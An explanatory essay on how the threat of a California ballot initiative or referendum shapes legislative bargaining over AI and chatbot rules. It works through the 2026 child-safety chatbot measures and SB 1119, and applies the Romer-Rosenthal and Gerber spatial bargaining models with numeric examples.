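# How the threat of a popular vote changes legislative bargaining over AI rules

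## The initiative and the two ways it changes law

An initiative is a proposed law or constitutional amendment that reaches a popular vote by petition, without the legislature's consent. In the US states that allow initiatives, any person, group or company that can gather enough signatures can start one, and whoever files it is called its proponent. A proponent can change the law by winning the popular vote, or without one if legislators would rather pass their own bill than leave the matter to the ballot.

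California may have seen a case of this in 2026. Early that year Common Sense Media, a child-safety advocacy group, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, jointly proposed an initiative on children and companion chatbots, which are designed for or capable of sustained personal conversation. They halted the effort before the measure reached voters. Yet on September 10 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a law on the same subject. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI backed the law, which limits the time minors can spend with a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents to signs of self-harm. The bill sought to build on the framework in the abandoned initiative, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing.

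It is harder to tell whether the initiative caused the law. The answer depends partly on how far the measure had progressed and what its proponents could still do with it.

### Forms of the device

An initiated statute is an ordinary law. An initiated constitutional amendment changes the state constitution, which ranks above statutes, and it usually takes more signatures. A referendum is a petition for a popular vote on whether to cancel a law the legislature has passed. The economist Matsusaka (2025) points out that many writers use "referendum" for any ballot measure. They call this petition a "veto referendum". The state counts below come from the table in *States with initiative or referendum* on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

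| Device | States that have it | Signatures needed in California, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiated statute | 21 | 546,651 |
| Initiated constitutional amendment | 18 | 874,641 |
| Referendum | 23 | 546,651 |

Twenty-six states have at least one of the three, and 24 have the initiative in some form. Mississippi is one of the 24, but its initiative can't be used because the state constitution requires signatures from five congressional districts and the state has had only four since 2001. Its supreme court held in 2021 that no petition could comply. Maryland and New Mexico have only the referendum. Florida allows initiated amendments but not initiated statutes, so a group that wanted to pass an AI rule by popular vote there would have to write it into the constitution. New York, whose legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2025, has neither the initiative nor the referendum, so legislators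 there face no threat of a petition.

States also differ in whether an initiative goes to the legislature before the voters. A direct initiative goes to the ballot once it has enough signatures. An indirect initiative goes first to the legislature, which has a fixed number of days to adopt it, and voters decide only if legislators reject it or do nothing, as Ballotpedia's *What states allow citizens to initiate ballot measures* (2024) explains. Massachusetts uses the indirect form, as does Ohio for statutes. In Ohio, proponents need 124,046 signatures to put a proposal before the legislature and as many again to take it to the ballot. In Alaska and Wyoming, a petition becomes void if the legislature passes a substantially similar law, according to MultiState, a government-relations firm that tracks state bills. In such states, bargaining between proponents and the legislature is part of the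 official procedure. California's initiative is direct (each petition carries the heading "Initiative Measure to Be Submitted Directly to the Voters"), so any bargaining there has to happen outside the official procedure.

### From draft to ballot in California

The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017) sets out the steps. A proponent writes the text and sends it to the state attorney general with $2,000, which is refunded if the measure qualifies within two years. The public then has 30 days to comment. The proponent can amend the text during that period and for five days afterward, as long as the changes are "reasonably germane" to the original subject. After that, nobody can correct a mistake or trade away a clause. This is awkward when writing rules for a technology that changes every few months. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot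 Box* (2025) notes that chatbot language drafted in 2025 would not have become law until 2027.

The attorney general next writes the official title and summary, in at most 100 words. State finance officials have 50 days from filing to estimate what the measure would cost, and the attorney general has another 15 to finish. Signatures may be collected only after that.

Proponents have up to 180 days to collect signatures and may pay people to do it. A statute needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and an amendment needs 8 percent. The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide* gives the current figures as 546,651 and 874,641. The requirement changes with turnout. A statute needed 365,880 signatures in 2017, and the November 2026 vote for governor will reset the number. Once proponents have a quarter of the total, they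 must notify the state, and committees of both houses must then hold a joint hearing on the measure, but the legislature can neither amend it nor keep it off the ballot.

Counties then count the signatures and check a random sample. The petition passes this check if the sample projects more than 110 percent of the required number of valid signatures, and fails if it projects less than 95 percent. In between, counties check every signature. Qualification, the official finding that a petition has enough valid signatures to go on the ballot, takes two steps in California. A measure with enough verified signatures is "eligible". It becomes "qualified" on the 131st day before the general election, when the Secretary of State certifies the list. For the election of November 3, 2026, that day was June 25, and the California Secretary of State (2026) certified nine initiatives and five measures from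 the legislature.

Proponents can have much less than the full 180 days to gather signatures. One of the two AI child-safety initiatives received its title and summary on February 10, 2026, 135 days before the June 25 deadline. Counties may take up to 38 working days to count and sample signatures, so to be safe, the proponents had about 80 days to collect more than half a million valid signatures.

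Neither AI measure came close to qualifying for the ballot. The California Secretary of State (2026) lists both as "failed". The one filed by James Steyer of Common Sense Media failed on July 7, and the February one failed on August 21. A measure fails automatically on the ninth business day after its collection period ends if nobody hands in signatures, and each failed on exactly that day. Neither entry has the note, which appears beside a measure on attorneys' contracts in the same list, that a quarter of the signatures had come in. The proponents therefore let their petitions lapse and never had a measure to withdraw from the ballot.

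Measures that qualify face a campaign and then a vote, which in California requires a simple majority. Some states require more. Nevada's voters must approve an amendment at two general elections in a row, and in Massachusetts the votes cast on an initiative must also equal at least 30 percent of all votes in the election, according to *Initiative Process 101*, an overview by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Campaigns in a large state are expensive. In California's 2020 fight over the employment status of drivers for Uber, Lyft and similar companies, the two sides raised a combined $224 million, a record for a single measure.

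Most proposed initiatives never reach the ballot. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*, counted 2,152 initiatives submitted in California since 1911. Of these, 401 reached the ballot and 35 percent of those passed, producing about 140 new laws, or one for every fifteen filings.

### The right to withdraw

Until 2014, the proponent of a California initiative could withdraw it only before submitting the signatures. After that, the measure went to voters even if the proponent had come to prefer a bill in the legislature. SB 1253, enacted that year, lets proponents withdraw an initiative until it qualifies for the ballot (LegiScan, *SB 1253*, 2014). It also lengthened the signature-collection period from 150 days to 180 and set qualification on the 131st day before the election, so the withdrawal deadline is known in advance. The League of Women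 Voters of California's *Governor Brown Signs Ballot Reform Measure* quotes Darrell Steinberg, the state senator who wrote the bill, as saying the change allowed for "the possibility of reasoned compromise".

Proponents who submit their signatures earlier have more time to bargain once their measure is eligible for the ballot. The proponents of a tax measure that became eligible on April 21, 2026 had 65 days to bargain, while those behind a measure on political spending by health care unions, eligible on June 5, had 20.

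The current rule, reproduced in Justia's *CA Elec Code § 9604* (2025), explicitly permits "good faith bargaining between competing interests to secure legislative approval" of what the measure contains. A proponent can therefore agree to withdraw a measure in exchange for legislation, but SB 1253 makes it a crime to seek money or anything else of value for withdrawing a petition once it is on file with elections officials.

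A proponent who withdraws an initiative before the bill passes has only the legislators' promise to pass it, and legislators who pass the bill first might find the initiative on the ballot anyway. To address this, an amendment in effect since January 2024 lets proponents who have filed their signatures give notice of a withdrawal that takes effect only if the state enacts a particular bill before the day of qualification. The notice identifies the exact version of the bill and lapses if legislators later amend that version. Proponents may also cancel the notice at any time before the bill is enacted. The amendment covers only measures with signatures on file, so the AI proponents of 2026 could not have used it.

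By mid-June 2026, Ballotpedia (2026) counted 14 initiatives withdrawn under the 2014 law after gathering enough signatures.

### The referendum as a brake

Opponents of a new law in California have 90 days from its enactment to gather the same 546,651 signatures. If they succeed, the law does not take effect unless voters approve it. A 2022 law against new oil and gas wells near homes and schools went on hold when a petition against it qualified. Urgency statutes, tax levies and some other laws are exempt. A referendum can qualify much later than an initiative, up to 31 days before the election, according to the California Secretary of State's *Initiative and Referendum Qualification Status* (2026).

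So a company that dislikes a new rule can delay it with a referendum petition, even if voters later uphold the law. An AI firm or a safety group could in principle threaten legislators with an initiative for doing too little or with a referendum for doing too much.

### Why AI rules are exposed

In the United States, the states write many of the rules for AI. MultiState tracked 1,126 AI-related bills across all 50 states in the 2025 sessions. Congress had passed no general AI statute by early December 2026, so state legislatures often decide whether a rule becomes law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to start legal challenges to state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, but Klaus and colleagues noted that the order suggested leaving child safety to the states. That makes children's use of chatbots a comparatively safe subject for a state initiative.

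After a governor vetoes a bill, an initiative is an obvious next step for its supporters, because they already have a finished text and the governor cannot veto an initiative. Newsom signed more than twenty AI-related bills in two years, but he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and AB 1064, a 2025 bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. A week after he rejected AB 1064, Common Sense Media filed an initiative that reused much of the bill's language.

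Until recently, initiatives were seldom used to make technology policy. Klaus and colleagues could name only two earlier California measures on emerging technologies, the 2020 measure on ride-hailing drivers and a 2022 measure on electric vehicles. The filings for 2026 went well beyond chatbots. One, by Poornima Ramarao, would have created a state board to oversee research nonprofits that convert to for-profit status, and would have required developers of advanced AI to get the board's approval before materially expanding their systems' capabilities. In August, it failed to qualify for the ballot.

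### Direct and indirect effects

When voters approve a measure and the law changes, that is the initiative's direct effect. Its indirect effect is the change in what the legislature passes because a vote is possible or threatened. (The indirect initiative of Massachusetts is a procedure, and indirect effects can arise under either procedure.)

Both effects depend on how voters compare a measure with the law that stays in force if the measure fails. For California's chatbot initiatives, that law was SB 243 of 2025, which requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. A parent who found an initiative too weak might still have voted for it as an improvement on SB 243.

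The outcome then depends on the median voter, who wants stricter rules than half the electorate and looser rules than the other half. If a measure is stricter than the current law and the median voter prefers it, everyone who wants stricter rules than the median voter will normally prefer it too, and together they make a majority. If the median voter prefers the current law, everyone who wants looser rules than the median voter will normally prefer it too, and the measure loses.

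It was unclear where that voter stood on chatbots in 2025. MultiState thought it "probably a smart bet" that Californians would approve a strict measure, and cited a poll in which 72 to 79 percent of respondents wanted AI companies held liable for various kinds of chatbot advice. Klaus and colleagues had asked Californians how concerned they were about family members using AI for companionship. They found 46 percent very or somewhat concerned and 43 percent not, and saw no clear mandate. The polls asked different enough questions that both results could be right, and neither asked people to choose between a particular measure and SB 243.

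The initiative's direct effects, the 140 or so approved measures, are easy to count. Its indirect effects are harder to count because a bill passed under threat looks the same in the statute book as any other bill. Matsusaka, who favours wider use of direct democracy, says the indirect effects are supported only by "anecdotes and some statistical evidence."

The committee's analysis ties the content of California's chatbot law to the initiative. This is fairly good evidence that the initiative influenced the drafting, but much weaker evidence that it produced the law. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a week before Common Sense Media filed anything, he committed in his veto message to developing a chatbot bill the following year. The legislature had shown it was willing to regulate by passing SB 243 and AB 1064 before there was any petition, and the state senate approved SB 1119 by 39 votes to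 0. If the prospect of a vote moved anyone, it was most likely the governor, who vetoed a strict bill in 2025 and signed a more detailed one eleven months later.

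## How a threatened vote moves the legislature's choice

A spatial model is the usual way to explain how an initiative can change a law before anyone votes. The model places every possible policy on a line and gives each player an ideal point, the policy that player would choose alone. Players like a policy less the further it lies from their ideal point. In the examples below, the line measures how strict a state's AI rules are, from 0 for no rules to 10 for the strictest rules anyone proposes.

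### The agenda setter

The model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978), a study of places where residents vote on school budgets and other local spending. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that often only one proposal is on offer. A school superintendent proposes a budget, and residents either approve it or fall back on whatever the law prescribes, which might be last year's budget or no money at all. Economists had mostly assumed instead that majority rule gives the median voter the amount he or she wants, because two candidates competing for a majority would both promise it. Romer and Rosenthal called whoever makes the proposal the agenda setter, and they assumed that the setter wants to spend as much as possible.

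Such a setter asks for the most that a majority will accept over the fallback. Suppose a setter wants the strictest possible AI rules and the median voter's ideal point is 7. If the law in force stands at 6, the median voter will accept any measure up to 8, which is as far from 7 as 6 is. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. If the law stands at 5, the limit is 9, and if it stands at 4, the limit is 10. If the law already stands at 7 or above, the setter can't get a majority for anything stricter. A weak law therefore gives the setter more power than a moderate one.

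Romer and Rosenthal showed that most voters can be better off when the setter may raise some tax without asking them, because the setter can then no longer threaten them with having no schools. By the same reasoning, they thought a proposal in Congress to make federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years might strengthen any agency whose program most members were unwilling to lose. They also saw a way to test the model in Oregon, where a school district could levy a certain amount without a vote, and that amount grew by 6 percent a year from a base set in 1916. Other things being equal, they expected districts with a low base, and so a worse fallback, to spend more.

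In a footnote, they suggested that the model also suits "California-style popular initiatives", because putting an alternative on the ballot is expensive. If so, the range of chatbot measures that could win a popular vote would be widest in a state with no chatbot law. California's legislature passed SB 243 in 2025, which made the fallback (the law that stays in force if an initiative fails) stricter and so narrowed the range of even stricter measures that voters would prefer to it.

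### Legislators who look ahead

Romer and Rosenthal's setter takes the fallback as given, but legislators can change it before the vote and may do so if they expect a measure. The political scientist Gerber added this to the model in a working paper, *Are Legislators Afraid of Initiatives?* (1993). She then tested it on state laws about parental consent for teenage abortions in *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (1996). She gave a simpler version of the model in a chapter of *Citizens as Legislators* (1998), edited by Bowler, Donovan and Tolbert.

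Her model has three players: the legislature, an interest group that may become a proponent, and the median voter. The legislature moves first and either passes a law or keeps the existing one. The group then decides whether to file an initiative, and if it does, it pays for the petition and the campaign. If there is a measure, the median voter chooses between it and the legislature's law. All three know each other's ideal points, so legislators can work out in advance which laws would provoke a measure and what it would contain.

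The group's threat is credible if it could write a measure that voters would accept and that would benefit the group by more than the petition costs. Gerber measures this cost in the same units as the policy, so a cost of 2 means the group will pay for an initiative only if it moves the law by more than 2 points.

### A worked example

In one example, the legislature's ideal point is 3, the median voter's is 7, and the proponent's is 10. The proponent is perhaps a child-safety group, and petitioning lowers its payoff by 2 points.

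If the legislature passes the law it likes best, at 3, the proponent can file a measure at 10 and win, because the median voter is 3 points from the measure and 4 points from the law. The proponent gains 7 points at a cost of 2. The legislators end up with a law 7 points from the one they wanted.

They can do better by passing something stricter. Call their law x, and suppose it lies between 4 and 7. The strictest measure that voters will accept is as far above 7 as x is below it, which puts it at 14 − x. The proponent's gain is the distance between the measure and the law:

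(14 − x) − x = 14 − 2x

The proponent files only if 14 − 2x is greater than 2, which means x is below 6. So the legislature passes 6. The proponent could still win a measure at 8, but its gain of 2 points would only equal its cost of 2, so it does not file. The law moves from 3 to 6 without a petition.

The legislature stops 1 point short of the median voter, which is half the proponent's cost. Each point that legislators concede takes 2 points from the proponent's possible gain, since it raises the law by 1 and lowers the strictest acceptable measure by 1. Gerber gives the same rule in a note to her chapter. The cost of the petition therefore decides how much the threat is worth:

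| Cost to the proponent | Law the legislature passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 or more | 3 |

If the petition is free, the median voter gets exactly what he or she wants. In *Direct and Indirect Initiatives*, a survey of such models, Hug (2001) explains that Steunenberg reached the same result in a 1992 model in which voters can propose alternatives at no cost. If the petition costs 6, the legislature has to go only to 4. If it passed anything below 4, voters would accept even a measure at 10, so the proponent would gain 10 − x. That gain can never be more than 7, because the legislature has no reason to pass anything below 3. Once the petition costs 7 or more, the legislature therefore passes 3, as if the initiative did not exist. Gerber concluded in her working paper that whether legislators are constrained depends largely on the players' preferences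 and on election laws that affect the cost of an initiative.

In this example, the median voter gains much more from the threat of a vote than from an actual vote. A vote between 3 and 10 moves the law from 4 points to 3 points away from the median voter's ideal, while the threat brings it within 1 point. When a measure does go to a vote, most of the benefit goes to the proponent, who writes it to be only just acceptable to the median voter.

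A moderate proponent has less effect. If the child-safety group's ideal point were 6 instead of 10, it would never propose anything stricter than 6. Its gain would be 6 − x, so with a cost of 2 the legislature could stop at 4. A group at 5 would have no effect, while groups at 8, 9 and 10 would all get a law of 6. As long as everyone's position is common knowledge, the median voter at 7 is therefore better off with a group at 10 than with a group at 6, even though the group at 6 is much closer to the voter's own view.

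In Gerber's model, the proponent writes the measure after seeing the law, but in California the text is fixed soon after filing. A proponent who can write the text only once should therefore ask for less than it wants. Suppose a group wants 10. If it files a measure at 10, the legislature can defeat it by passing a law just above 4, which voters will prefer. If it files at 8, the legislature must pass a law at 6 to defeat it.

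In indirect-initiative states, the proponent moves first. Hug modeled this order and assumed that the proponent knows the median voter's position while legislators do not. In his model, the law followed the median voter's wishes less closely than under the direct initiative.

### Who can use the threat

The same arithmetic applies when a company wants looser rules. Suppose the legislature is at 9, the median voter is still at 7, and an industry proponent at 0 faces a petition cost of 2. If the law x is above 7, the loosest measure voters will accept is again 14 − x, so the proponent gains 2x − 14. A law at 9 would let the industry win a measure at 5 and gain 4 points. The legislature prevents this by passing 8, which reduces the gain to 2, no more than the petition costs. If the petition cost 4 or more, the legislature could keep its law at 9.

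If the legislature is back at 3 and the industry proponent is still at 0, any measure looser than 3 takes the law further from the median voter and loses, so legislators can ignore the industry's petition however well funded it is. A safety group at 10 is just as powerless when the legislature is at 9. Gerber states generally that a group poses no threat when the legislature's ideal point lies between the group's and the median voter's. Matsusaka (2012), in *Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process*, makes the same point about all such models: when everyone has complete information, legislators respond only to a threat to move the law toward the median voter.

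A threatened vote can help only a group that wants to move the law toward the median voter's position. Money makes it easier to qualify a measure by petition, so it can make the threat credible for a group that voters would support anyway, but not for one that wants to move the law away from what voters want. In California, safety advocates have the leverage if most voters want stricter chatbot rules than the legislature and governor would otherwise adopt, and companies have it if the state adopts stricter rules than most voters want.

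A referendum gives companies fewer options than an initiative because voters can choose only between the new law and the old one. Suppose the legislature replaces a law at 3 with one at 9. The median voter, at 7, prefers the new law, so a referendum against it fails, although an initiative at 5.5 would have beaten it. If the old law were at 6, voters would reject the law at 9, and the legislature could go no higher than 8.

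### Where the assumptions fail

If the model held exactly, no initiative would ever reach the ballot. Legislators would foresee every credible threat and concede just enough to stop it, and groups without a credible threat would not file. Yet hundreds of initiatives have reached the ballot in California alone, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail regularly. Robinson (2021) also points to measures in the 2020 election that changed how states draw electoral districts, legalized drugs that federal law prohibits and adjusted tax rates.

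Conversely, a threat that works perfectly leaves no petition to study. In 1993, California's legislature changed the state's main environmental review law after earlier attempts had failed. A business coalition, Citizens Against Red Tape, had lobbied for the changes and hired a public relations firm that specialized in ballot measures. Environmentalists took this as a sign that an initiative was coming, but the coalition denied considering one. In her chapter for Bowler and colleagues, Gerber suggests that a threat may have been at work, but says it is impossible to know whether the coalition's effort caused the law to pass.

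Legislators in the model know what voters want, what the proponent wants and how much the proponent can spend. In practice they have to guess. Matsusaka notes that a legislature that misjudges voters may even move the law away from voters' preferences to satisfy an extreme group.

Voters may not understand the measure either. *Campaign Competition and Policy Responsiveness in Direct Legislation Elections* (Gerber and Lupia 1995) models voters who know the current law but are unsure where the measure lies on the policy line. If they are sufficiently unsure, the proponent can propose its own ideal point and win, even if the result is much worse for voters than the current law. Campaign spending gives voters some information. Suppose the law lies at 0.7 on a line from 0 to 1, and voters know that the campaign is worth its cost to the proponent only for a change of at least 0.15. When they see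 the proponent spend, they can rule out everything between 0.55 and 0.85. They then know that the change is large, but not whether it goes in the direction they want. An opponent's warning can tell them the direction if they have reason to believe it.

The model assumes sincere voting, meaning that people vote for whichever policy they like better. This is safe in a single yes-or-no vote, since nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. It's less safe if another vote may follow. A voter whose preferred policy is at 7, facing a law at 5 and a measure at 8.5, should vote yes if this is the last chance, but might vote no in the hope of a measure at 7 two years later. Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 article deals with a single vote at which everyone turns out. Their 1979 sequel, "Bureaucrats Versus Voters," covers repeated elections and uncertain turnout.

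Voters may also reject a complicated measure because they fear that what they don't understand will hurt them, which weakens the threat. Suppose the median voter at 7 votes yes only if the measure is at least 1 point closer to 7 than the law is. The strictest acceptable measure falls from 14 − x to 13 − x, and with a cost of 2 the legislature can stop at 5.5. If people dislike rules that are too strict more than rules that are too loose, the strictest measure that can pass is looser than this calculation implies. Romer and Rosenthal showed that with uneven preferences of this kind, the voter who decides the outcome need not be the median voter.

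A single proponent can push its measure as far as 14 − x because voters have no third choice. Suppose the law is at 3, the measure is at 10, and an industry group files a rival initiative at 4.5. The median voter likes the rival best of the three. The industry group would rather keep the law at 3, but it loses much less with 4.5 than with 10. If anyone could file a rival cheaply, and voters could pick the nearest of several measures, only a measure at 7 would be safe from rivals. The original proponent's gain would shrink to 7 − x, and the legislature could deter a petition that costs 2 by moving the law only to 5. Romer and Rosenthal asked whether competition for the setter's role would lead to the median voter's choice, but did not answer the question.

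An opponent can also change the measure without filing anything. Gerber and Lupia proved that adding an opposition campaign helps voters only if the opponent shares their interests and voters believe its claims. Otherwise the campaign makes no difference, or it harms voters because a proponent who fears it may write the measure to placate the opponent instead of them. A rich AI company could have this effect just by being ready to spend on a campaign.

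The model treats the legislature as one actor with one ideal point, but passing a law takes two houses and a governor, and any of them can stop it. Boehmke, Osborn and Schilling, in *How partisan gridlock in state legislatures encourages the use of citizen initiatives*, found that states use initiatives more as the legislators whose votes are needed to overcome a filibuster or a veto move further from the median voter. This helps explain why measures reach the ballot. A majority may want to pass a law at 6 to avoid a ballot measure, but if one holdout blocks the bill, as Newsom did with AB 1064, the law stays at 3 and the proponent goes ahead.

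The threat of a popular vote is weaker if the measure might not take effect as written. Courts can strike down an approved measure, and officials can fail to enforce it. In *Direct Democracy, Indirect Results*, Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins studied when governments limit the impact of initiatives that have passed. Suppose voters expect the measure to take effect as written, but the state carries out only half of the change. The proponent's gain also halves, to 7 − x, and the legislature can stop at 5 instead of 6.

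### Bills with several issues

The assumption that policies lie on one line is the hardest to apply to AI rules. A bill on children's chatbots may contain age checks, time limits, alerts to parents and a private right of action, which lets the people harmed sue. Someone can want strict age checks and no lawsuits, or the reverse. Hug thinks this assumption is hardly a restriction, because an initiative often has to stick to one issue. That reasoning works for a vote on one tax rate but less well for AI, because a measure on the single subject of children and chatbots can still contain several separate choices.

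In a simple example, a bill has only two provisions, age checks and a private right of action, and voters fall into three equal groups. Each number is a group's gain or loss compared with having neither provision.

| Voters | Age checks only | Right to sue only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want age checks | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Want the right to sue | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Want neither | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each provision would lose by two groups to one on its own, but a legislature that passes both has the support of two groups out of three, because each of the first two groups gets the provision it cares about most. If a company then files an initiative to repeal only the right to sue, it passes, because the voters who want age checks and those who want neither provision each gain 1 point from the repeal. A second initiative, against the age checks, passes with the votes of those who wanted the right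 to sue and those who want neither. The state ends up with neither provision, though two-thirds of voters preferred both to neither. A single initiative to repeal both would have failed.

Whatever the legislature does here, some majority prefers something else. A majority prefers both provisions to neither, neither to age checks alone, and age checks alone to both. There is no median voter, so legislators have no 14 − x to calculate. *Direct Democracy and the Stability of State Policy* (Glazer and McGann, 2005) traces the general result to McKelvey's 1976 proof that, when there are several issues, some majority will almost always support replacing one package with another.

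Glazer and McGann also set out a reply to this objection. If each initiative covers only one issue, it moves policy on that issue to the position of the issue's median voter, and Gerber's model works for each provision separately. But initiatives can break up the trades that legislators use to pass a package. They cite Linder's explanation of why Swiss women did not get the vote until the early 1970s. Elsewhere, politicians could make women's suffrage part of a larger deal, while in Switzerland a majority of men had to approve it by itself.

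Glazer and McGann tested whether the initiative makes policy more or less stable by comparing spending in five categories across all 50 states from 1980 to 2002. They found no significant difference between states with and without it. But spending is a poor stand-in for a bundle of AI rules, because federal grants drove much of the variation. For a chatbot bill with several provisions, the model that places policies on a single line is most reliable when the parties have settled every provision but one.

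## When a threat is believed

In Gerber's model, a proponent that pays for a petition is sure to reach the ballot and can work out in advance whether its measure will win. A real proponent may pay for signatures and fall short, or reach the ballot and lose. Its threat is therefore credible only if

chance of qualifying × chance of winning × gain > cost

The gain is how much better off the proponent would be under its measure than under the law the legislature would otherwise leave in force. The cost covers signatures, lawyers and the campaign. Legislators can only guess at these amounts.

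In the earlier example, with the legislature at 3, the median voter at 7, the proponent at 10 and a petition cost of 2 points, the legislature passed a law at 6 to head off a measure that was certain to succeed. Now suppose that any measure the median voter would accept has the same overall chance of qualifying and winning. The law that just deters the proponent then looks like this:

| Chance of qualifying and winning | Law the legislature passes |
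|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 40% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 3.3 |
| 28% or less | 3 |

The proponent can gain at most 7 points, so with a 28 percent chance of winning, its expected gain is less than 2 points and the legislature can pass whatever it likes. This calculation slightly understates the proponent's leverage, because the proponent could raise its chance of winning by asking for less.

Legislators have good reason to take a proponent much more seriously once the signatures are in, because only the campaign is left to pay for. Suppose a new law would be worth $60 million to a company, the signatures cost $8 million, the campaign costs $20 million, and the measure would have a 60 percent chance of winning. Once the measure is on the ballot, the company will go ahead, because a $20 million campaign brings an expected gain of $36 million. Before the petition starts, paying for signatures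 makes sense only if the measure has at least a 50 percent chance of qualifying, since qualifying is worth an expected $16 million after campaign costs. A company that paid for signatures against worse odds would still campaign if the petition succeeded, because the $8 million would already be spent.

### Filing for attention

Filing an initiative costs $2,000 and can bring news coverage, new donors or a wider hearing for a cause, so it can be worthwhile even for a proponent who has no hope of reaching the ballot. Such a filing doesn't threaten legislators, so they have no reason to concede anything. But failing to reach the ballot doesn't show that a filing was a stunt, since many failed initiatives were probably serious attempts that ran out of money or time.

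Legislators can infer whether a proponent is serious from spending that a publicity stunt would not need, such as a contract with a signature-gathering firm. The filing date is also a clue, because a proponent who means to qualify a measure for the ballot has to leave enough time to collect signatures.

### The price of qualifying

In 2024, California initiative campaigns paid an average of $15.08 per required signature and nearly $8.5 million each, according to Ballotpedia. At that price, the signatures for a 2026 statute would cost about $8.2 million, and those for a constitutional amendment about $13.2 million. Starting late probably costs more because the campaign has to hire more people at once.

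In practice, a campaign needs more signatures than the legal minimum. A petition needs about 601,000 valid signatures to pass on the random sample alone and avoid a full check, which a late campaign has no time for. If one in five signatures were invalid, the campaign would have to collect about 750,000.

California's Secretary of State suggested that proponents of 2026 ballot measures submit their signatures by April 17 if they were relying on the sample check, and by January 12 if they might need the full check. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* lists these dates in its entry on one of several AI measures filed on December 1, 2025. The state cleared that measure for signature gathering on February 4, after the January date had passed and 72 days before the April one. Collecting 601,000 valid signatures in that time would require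 more than 8,300 a day.

### Titles, courts and donors

The attorney general, not the proponent, writes a measure's official title, which is the first thing many voters learn about it. Alexander Oldham, who filed the December measure described above, had proposed a "Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission" and, in a separate initiative, an "AI Safety Commission". The official title of one began "Regulates certain large artificial intelligence (AI) companies", according to *Initiative* (Hackeling 2026), a notice from the state's initiative coordinator to county officials. The other title referred to regulating certain public benefit corporations and nonprofits. Neither contained the word "safety" or "accountability", so Oldham would have had to explain to signers what the regulation was for.

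An official title can hurt a measure's chances. One 2026 measure would have raised the vote needed for certain local taxes to two-thirds. Its backers might have hoped for a title about protecting taxpayers, but the official title, according to Lassen News' *California Secretary of State announces proponent withdraws initiative*, began "Limits ability of voters to raise revenues for local government services".

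Opponents can also go to court. In June 2024, at the request of the legislature and the governor, the California Supreme Court removed a tax measure that had already qualified for the ballot. A legal challenge can therefore keep a measure off the ballot even after the proponent has paid for the signatures.

Courts sometimes help proponents instead. In 2026, residents of Trenton, Ohio, petitioned for a ban on data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. The city council declined to certify the petition, whose 336 valid signatures equalled 26 percent of the people who had voted in the last city election but only 4 percent of registered voters. The proponents sued, and the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city to put the ban to a vote (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). In the village of Ashville, an official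 refused to certify a petition for a referendum on an agreement to help build two data centers, on the ground that the village had adopted it as emergency legislation. The proponents sued there too, and the same court overruled her (Court News Ohio, *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*).

California also requires initiative campaigns to disclose their donors, and the state's Fair Political Practices Commission enforces the rules. The disclosure reports are legislators' best evidence of whether a proponent can pay for a petition. Disclosure can also discourage donations, because a company that pays for a measure against a competitor will have to defend its motives in public, and a donor who wants to stay anonymous may decide not to give.

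### Two California measures without money

Oldham withdrew both of his initiatives on February 26, 2026, three weeks after the state cleared them. One would have created an independent body with the power to license AI companies, and the other would have created a commission to oversee public benefit corporations and nonprofits that develop AI. He blamed pressure from OpenAI and said he had been naive to try, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026).

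OpenAI had complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission and asked it to look into Oldham's connections to the technology industry. The company also questioned whether he was tied to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, an anonymous group behind a separate measure aimed at OpenAI. Poornima Ramarao had filed that measure on the same day Oldham filed his. Oldham replied that he had never heard of the coalition. He described himself as a "nobody" who had worked for years in his family's boat chartering business, and said he had written the proposals without lawyers or consultants, though with some help from chatbots on legal points.

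OpenAI had some reason to ask, since several measures on overlapping subjects had arrived on the same day and the public is entitled to know who pays for an initiative. But the shared date is weak evidence of coordination, because by December anyone aiming for the November 2026 ballot was running out of time. A complaint also weighs more heavily on one person than on an organised campaign with lawyers, so in terms of the condition, it raised Oldham's cost.

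The threat was weak even before the complaint. Oldham withdrew 50 days before the suggested hand-in date, and at the 2024 price, signatures for both measures would have cost about $16.5 million. If his account is right, his chance of qualifying was close to zero from the start and legislators could ignore him. If he had had a rich backer, as OpenAI suspected, the threat would have been much more serious. OpenAI may have complained partly because it could not tell whether he had one.

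Ramarao is the mother of the late OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji. Her measure would have let a state board reverse a research nonprofit's conversion to for-profit status. Ballotpedia noted that this power would have covered OpenAI because it reached back to January 1, 2024. The measure would also have required such organisations to keep using their assets for the charitable purposes they had acquired them for.

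Undoing OpenAI's restructuring could easily be worth more to a competitor than the price of a petition. The campaign's website carried an open letter asking for money from "Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Vitalik Buterin, Jeff Bezos" and other rich people. All of them could afford a petition, and some ran companies that compete with OpenAI. But the letter also made it clear to legislators and OpenAI that the campaign didn't yet have the money. Nobody gave enough, and the measure failed to qualify.

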